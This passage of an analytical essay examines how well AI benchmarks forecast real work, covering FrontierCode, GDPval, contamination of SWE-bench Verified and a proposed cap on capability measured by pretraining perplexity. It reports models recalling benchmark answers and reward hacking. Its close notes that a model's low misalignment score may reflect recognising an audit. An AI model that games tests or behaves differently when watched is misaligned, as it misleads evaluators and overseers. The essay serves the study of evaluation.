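FrontierCode 2.0 is designed to be more like the work its scores are meant to forecast. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects built the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A solution scores zero if it misses any essential requirement; otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the requirements. Compared with the previous version, the tasks come from 55% more projects, and the model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

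Cognition contrasts FrontierCode's tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4, whose instructions describe in detail what the program must do, what it can leave out and how fast it must run. FrontierCode's instructions leave more for the model to work out. For example, if a report describes a bug in one place and related code has the same bug, a thorough programmer will fix both without being asked. Its tasks resemble ordinary work more closely, which is a reason to expect better forecasts, but only a comparison with actual decisions could show that the forecasts are better.

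FrontierCode does not make that comparison, because it applies criteria that maintainers wrote in advance and doesn't submit the code to a project. Its standard may even be stricter than the maintainers' own, so some code that they accepted might fail the benchmark. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's checks frequently found subtle problems in the merged versions, including a security vulnerability in one. The benchmark also lacks outside confirmation, since Epoch AI reviewed version 1.1 and concluded "Not enough info". Cognition sells coding agents and has an interest in the results, although the new version was unfavorable to its own model.

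In METR's study, maintainers reviewed individual fixes and would not have merged about half of those that passed the automated tests. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on the models' abilities, because the models had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer would. A firm whose engineers review a model's code and send it back for changes might get much more useful work from the same model. So a benchmark's predictive validity can differ between firms that use the same model in different ways.

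#### Benchmarks modelled on occupations

If a benchmark predicts best when it resembles the work, a buyer should prefer one built for a particular occupation. According to Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea by building benchmarks for individual occupations and comparing how well these and general benchmarks predicted scores on GDPval. The occupational benchmarks did as well or better in most comparisons.

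That is encouraging, but the comparison covered only ten models. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.34 and 0.95, so small differences between benchmarks could easily be due to chance. GDPval is itself a benchmark, so Wan and colleagues showed that one imitation of professional work can predict another. Their result is useful only to the extent that GDPval scores reflect performance in actual work.

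OpenAI built GDPval with hundreds of experts to represent a wide range of jobs in the United States economy. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry professionals soon after the benchmark's release, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark doesn't fully reflect real work. The small economic effects are weak evidence for this by themselves, because they also depend on prices, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise. Models could reach parity even on a perfect measure of professional skill years before economic statistics changed.

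Direct tests of paid work give better evidence. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and computer-aided design. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and count a project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good. The index is still a benchmark, because its tasks are fixed, but its standard is what a paying client would accept.

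At the index's release, the best agent could automate only 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 had already matched professionals on GDPval, but GPT-5.5, a later model in the same series, matched them on few of the freelance projects. Parity on GDPval would therefore have been a very poor forecast of performance on freelance projects. This doesn't show that GDPval misjudged the tasks it contains, because the freelance projects cover different fields and many require large files and specialised software.

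The newer models did more of this work, as forecast. All three scored higher than every agent tested before them, though the Center for AI Safety had also given them better supporting software, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

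## When forecasts fail on new systems, new tasks or under training pressure

A validity coefficient is specific to the systems and tasks researchers used to measure it, and to how much attention developers were giving the test at the time. People mostly want forecasts about other cases, such as next month's model, a kind of work nobody has tried yet, or a benchmark that developers have since started to train for.

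In the two-ability model, Test T correlated at 0.32 with the broad criterion B. If the next generation of systems has one standard deviation more repair skill and no more general capability, scores on T rise by 0.8 and the forecast of B rises by about 0.26, but B does not change. Within the new generation, T still correlates with B at 0.32, so a researcher who rechecked only the correlation would miss the forecast error.

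One safeguard is to check whether the same score predicts the same outcome, on average, in old and new systems. Psychologists have long used this check to look for bias against groups of people. It works well for forecasts, but it can be badly misleading about what the scores measure.

### Equal prediction and equal measurement

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members with the same level of the attribute get the same expected score. It has prediction invariance if members with the same score have the same expected level of the criterion. In 1997 the psychologist Roger Millsap showed that the two conflict under realistic conditions. As Borsboom (2006) puts it in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, if two groups differ in their average level of the attribute and the test predicts equally for both, the test must be biased.

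In a simple example, ability averages 0 in an older generation of AI models and 1 in a newer one, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. A model's test score is its ability plus random error. Within each generation, the test's reliability is 0.8, meaning that ability accounts for 80% of the variance in scores. The criterion is an engineer's rating of the model's work, which rises one for one with ability in both generations and has its own, unrelated error.

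Now take an older model and a newer one that both score 1. The older model is one unit above its generation's average. On average a fifth of such a lead is luck, so its expected ability is 0.8. The newer model is exactly average for its generation, which gives no reason to suspect luck in either direction, and its expected ability is 1. Kelley's old method of pulling a score towards the group average gives the general rule, where x is the score, μ the generation's average ability and ρ the reliability:

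expected outcome = μ + ρ(x − μ) = ρx + (1 − ρ)μ

The expected rating for a model with test score x is 0.8x in the older generation and 0.8x + 0.2 in the newer one. A forecasting line fitted to the older models will therefore predict ratings for the newer ones that are 0.2 too low on average, even though the test is unbiased.

Suppose instead that the test gives every newer model a bonus of b, perhaps because some of the questions had leaked into its training data. The average newer model now scores 1 + b, and the rule becomes:

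expected outcome = ρx + (1 − ρ)μ − ρb

The two lines coincide when b = (1 − ρ)μ/ρ, which here is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With that bonus, the average newer model scores 1.25, and the older generation's line correctly predicts 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

A buyer who wants only forecasts should therefore prefer the biased test, since one line fits both generations. But anyone who used that test to measure improvement between generations would report a gain of 1.25 units when the true gain is 1. The shared line also may not fit later generations. If a third generation averages 2 and gets the same bonus of 0.25, forecasts from the line will be 0.2 too low.

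Evidence of construct validity would let an evaluator correct the forecasts before engineers rate any newer models. If the evaluator has good reason to think that the unbiased test measures the same ability equally in both generations, they can infer the true gap from the rise of 1 in the average score and add 0.2 to the forecasts. Without that evidence, a rise in the average could come from a gain in ability, a leak, or both, and only new ratings would show what the scores now predict.

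#### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes a single attribute, a criterion that depends on it in the same way in both generations, equal spreads and equal reliability. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, derives what happens when some of these fail. If an unbiased test has reliability ρ₁ in the older generation and ρ₂ in the newer, and the newer generation's average ability is higher by κ, the gap in expected ability at a score of x is:

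κ(1 − ρ₂) + (ρ₂ − ρ₁)x

The table gives this gap, which is how far the older generation's line falls short, at three scores.

| Case | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reliability 0.95 in both generations | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reliability 0.9 in the newer generation only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Newer models half as spread out in ability, same error | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

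In the last two rows the lines have different slopes, so no fixed bonus can make them coincide. The situation in the last row is probably common in AI, because leading models often have similar scores, as six of seven did on the older Terminal-Bench, and luck then explains more of the difference between them.

The conflict disappears if the generations have the same average ability and the same reliability, or if the test is perfectly reliable. The reliability that matters here is the share of score variance that comes from the attribute, which Sočan calls omega. AI benchmark scores are very repeatable, but a benchmark with repeatable scores can still have a low omega. For T as a measure of general capability, omega was only 0.16, so if the generations differed by one unit in general capability alone, the gap would be 0.84 for a criterion that rises one for one with general capability.

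The criterion may also be biased. If engineers rated all the newer models' work 0.2 too low, one line would fit both generations even though the test was unbiased. Equal prediction is therefore a reason to check the measurement for bias, but it does not prove that the measurement is biased.

#### How psychologists have used the check

Millsap's result had little effect. Borsboom points out that the main American testing standards, published two years later, still described a test as unbiased under "one broadly accepted definition" if the regression lines were the same in every group. Hunter and Schmidt observed that prediction invariance hardly ever fails and concluded that test bias was "scientifically dead". By Millsap's argument, they should have treated that finding as a reason to investigate.

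The effect can be small in practice. Sočan reanalysed data from a ten-item resilience questionnaire. People with more education scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on average, and their scores were slightly less reliable (an omega of 0.79 against 0.84). At the less educated group's average score, the formula gives a gap of only about 0.07 standard deviations.

Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, tested measurement invariance and prediction invariance together, using data on students at 176 American colleges. Earlier research had found that admission tests tend to overpredict ethnic minorities' college grades. After the researchers allowed for measurement error in the predictors, nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences between groups' prediction lines were no longer significant. Measurement invariance also failed. Black students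 scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on the SAT mathematics test than white students with the same standing on the common factor, while the writing test showed no such difference. The method assumes that at least one of the measures is unbiased, so these are estimates of relative bias. Still, they show that a test can fail both kinds of invariance at once, so unequal prediction isn't evidence that the measurement is sound.

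### Exams written for people

Language models differ from people far more than two generations of models differ from each other. A contract law exam leaves out most of what a lawyer needs, such as the ability to remember a client from one week to the next or notice that they are holding the wrong file. Examiners can skip these abilities because nearly everyone who passes has them. In people, years of study also tend to produce practical skill as well as the knowledge the exam tests.

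Suppose 90% of the people who pass an exam can keep track of a case for six months, but only 20% of the AI systems that pass can. If a job requires that ability, passing is a good predictor of job performance for people but a poor one for AI systems, even though the questions and marking are the same. Hendrycks and colleagues found this kind of unevenness in GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a combination hardly any human candidate would have.

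Exams designed for people may also fail to measure a model's understanding. In 2025 Mancoridis and colleagues introduced the term "Potemkin understanding" for a model's false appearance of understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built. They argue that a short exam can test understanding of a concept only because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. For example, some pupils think that every odd number is prime, and others think that 1 is prime. A teacher can catch both errors by asking about 9 and 1. A model might answer both questions correctly but make mistakes on numbers written out in words, which the teacher would never think to check.

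Mancoridis and colleagues asked language models to define concepts and then to use them, for example by recognising or producing instances. The models usually gave good definitions but often failed to apply them. One model correctly explained a rhyme scheme but could not complete a poem using it. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so it is weak evidence of how often current ones fail. The argument about short exams doesn't depend on the failure rate, though.

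One reply is that people, such as language learners, also state rules they can't follow. To show that a failure is specific to machines, researchers would have to give people the same definitions and applied tasks. They could also improve the exam by adding questions that test whether models can use the concepts, but to write those questions they would still need some idea of how models fail, which experience with human students doesn't provide.

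In the same year, Sühr and colleagues argued more broadly that researchers should develop tests specifically for AI, because psychologists calibrate human tests on human populations, and treating a machine's score as a measure of a human trait mistakes what kind of thing is being measured. One answer is Freiesleben's defence of human theories, which is that customers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever the test's designers intended. Another is Anastasi's. If scores on a law exam predict how well AI systems review contracts, a buyer can use the exam with a forecasting line fitted to AI systems, without calling the result legal ability.

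Neither answer fully meets the objection. A forecasting line fitted to AI systems is reliable only until the systems change. The human meaning of a word gives us a reason to test whether it applies to AI, but isn't evidence that it does. Tests designed for AI have a similar problem, because their designers must still show that the scores measure the same thing in next year's models.

### Training towards the test

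Once a benchmark score affects sales or reputations, developers have a reason to raise it any way they can. They may train the model on similar tasks, which may also improve its real work. The score may also rise through contamination, which is when the benchmark's questions and answers get into the training data, often by accident.

When training inflates benchmark scores, the effect on a forecast depends on whether all models gain equally. Suppose a model's benchmark score initially equals its skill at real work. If training then adds the same artificial gain to every score, the scores are too high, but the differences between models are still correct. If the gain varies between developers as much as skill does, and is unrelated to skill, the correlation between score and skill falls from 1 to 0.71 (1/√2). A buyer who picks the top scorer will then tend to get a model with an unusually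 large artificial gain.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented recent case. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. Its change must pass hidden tests, which check that the bug is fixed and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers screened out tasks with poor descriptions or unfair tests.

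OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not specify. One such task describes a single mathematical fault, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

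That makes about 82 bad tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Near that ceiling, further gains have to come mostly from tasks with inadequate descriptions, where having seen the answer helps.

Some models had already been exposed to the benchmark's tasks or their repairs. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies on each task, for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced an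 original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced the pattern that the repair had changed.

The 31 tasks are the closest the audit comes to measuring how much contamination raised scores. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six points by which the best score had risen in the previous half-year. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, so contamination on those tasks added at most about 6.2 points, though contamination on ordinary tasks could have added more. The questioning shows what models can recall when pressed, which is weaker evidence about what they use while working. A cleaner estimate would compare the same model's scores on these tasks and on equally difficult ones written after its training ended, although matching the difficulty is hard.

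OpenAI concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. The evidence supports this claim about prediction mainly at the top of the scale. A model that scores 20% is still almost certainly worse at repairing software than one that scores 80%, but buyers were comparing models in the high seventies. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning found rarer and milder contamination there, and no complete repair that a model could recite.

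### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed measuring AI capability by perplexity, which had never been used as a sales figure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested the measure. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

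Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The text is divided into tokens, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and there are N of them, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems or following instructions.

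In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons against relying on it as a limit. Both sides mix claims about prediction, measurement and gaming, and different evidence is relevant to each.

#### Does loss predict capability?

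Over several years, loss and capability have tracked each other very closely. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the loss of ten Anthropic models, three of them unreleased, and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Loss and score correlate at −0.98 across the ten models, a strength rarely seen in the validity coefficients of psychological tests.

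But three of the ten, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, have the same loss of 0.279, and their capability scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's models show the problem more clearly:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The correlation is −0.88 across all five models but 0.08 without GPT-6.2 Astra, so loss has almost no predictive value among the four older models. The first four rows come from Kaplan's side of the argument and make the point as strongly as possible, but they are still a real problem for a limit. A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

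The relationship between perplexity and capability scores also changes over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores on the Epoch index. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress would have continued under a fixed perplexity limit. A limit that corresponded to a score of 160 when regulators set it would correspond to about 167 a year later.

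This is a failure of prediction invariance, and Millsap's example is a reason for caution about its cause. If perplexity were a noisy measure of how good a pretrained model is, newer models would beat the forecast even without better methods in the later stages of training. Noise probably explains only a small part of the failure here, because Ivanov got similar results with web text, computer code and miscellaneous text. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' models, especially under a cap, when later training would be almost the only way left to improve them.

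Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, capability scores did not speed up as much. A line fitted to loss and capability scores from the earlier years would therefore have forecast a much larger jump in scores than the one that occurred.

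#### What does loss measure?

Loss directly measures how well a pretrained model predicts a particular text. It is disputed only when people treat it as a measure of the finished system's capability. Used that way, it has construct underrepresentation because it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this omission among four difficulties that Pachocki's own post names. They think it makes the proposal incomplete, but don't think it makes a limit harmful.

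Loss also varies for irrelevant reasons. Suppose one model divides a text into 100 tokens and gives each correct one a probability of 1/4, while another divides it into 50 longer tokens and gives each 1/16. Both give the whole text the same probability, but their perplexities are 4 and 16. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls such differences one of the proposal's two obvious problems, along with the missing later training. Ivanov's calculation partly remedies them by correcting for how each model divides text, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a dataset for all companies to share. At present OpenAI uses its own unpublished code as the text, so its 0.761 can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.237.

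A harder problem is that no theory connects a level of loss with particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki argues for perplexity partly in the hope that it will give warning of abilities that no test has yet revealed. Without such a theory, people can use perplexity to anticipate that new abilities are coming, but not to work out which ones to prepare for.

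#### Could developers game it?

The worry with SWE-bench Verified was that scores would look too good, but under a cap on capability, a developer would want its model's loss to look worse than it is. Both Ivanov and Larsen et al. use the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter.

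An auditor would spot that trick immediately. 机器之心 reports subtler examples from Kaplan, such as changing how training winds down or adding an objective other than predicting the next token. Developers might have legitimate reasons for some of these changes. Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, and would rely on technical auditors who can read the training methods and amend the standard as problems appear.

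Kaplan's main point here is that a company loses almost nothing by making its pretraining loss worse, because customers don't buy pretraining loss. To make a finished model look worse on a broad set of capability tests, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. That is a good reason to include such tests in any limit, but they can still be gamed. Companies that want higher scores for their advertisements have the opposite incentive, and contamination can then make a model look more capable than it is.

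#### What the limit is supposed to prevent

Even a perfect forecast of the capability index would not settle which measure to use. The limits exist to keep AI systems within what people can understand and monitor, so the measure should predict something like how often a system escapes oversight, or how much harm it does when it escapes. Neither company has published a validity coefficient for either outcome. Pachocki acknowledges the gap by listing "detachment from actionable evaluations" among the difficulties. Kaplan would track loss and capability scores together with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

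Kaplan's remaining objection concerns safety. Under a cap on loss, companies would have a reason to put heavier reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. They could do this openly and within the rules, so Kaplan is making a prediction about incentives, not disputing how well loss measures anything. Kaplan thinks the result could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, Kaplan gives misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through later training at the same time. Lower scores are better, and they fall as the pretrained models get stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it might be in a test. Its low score may reflect better behaviour or a better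 ability to recognise an audit.
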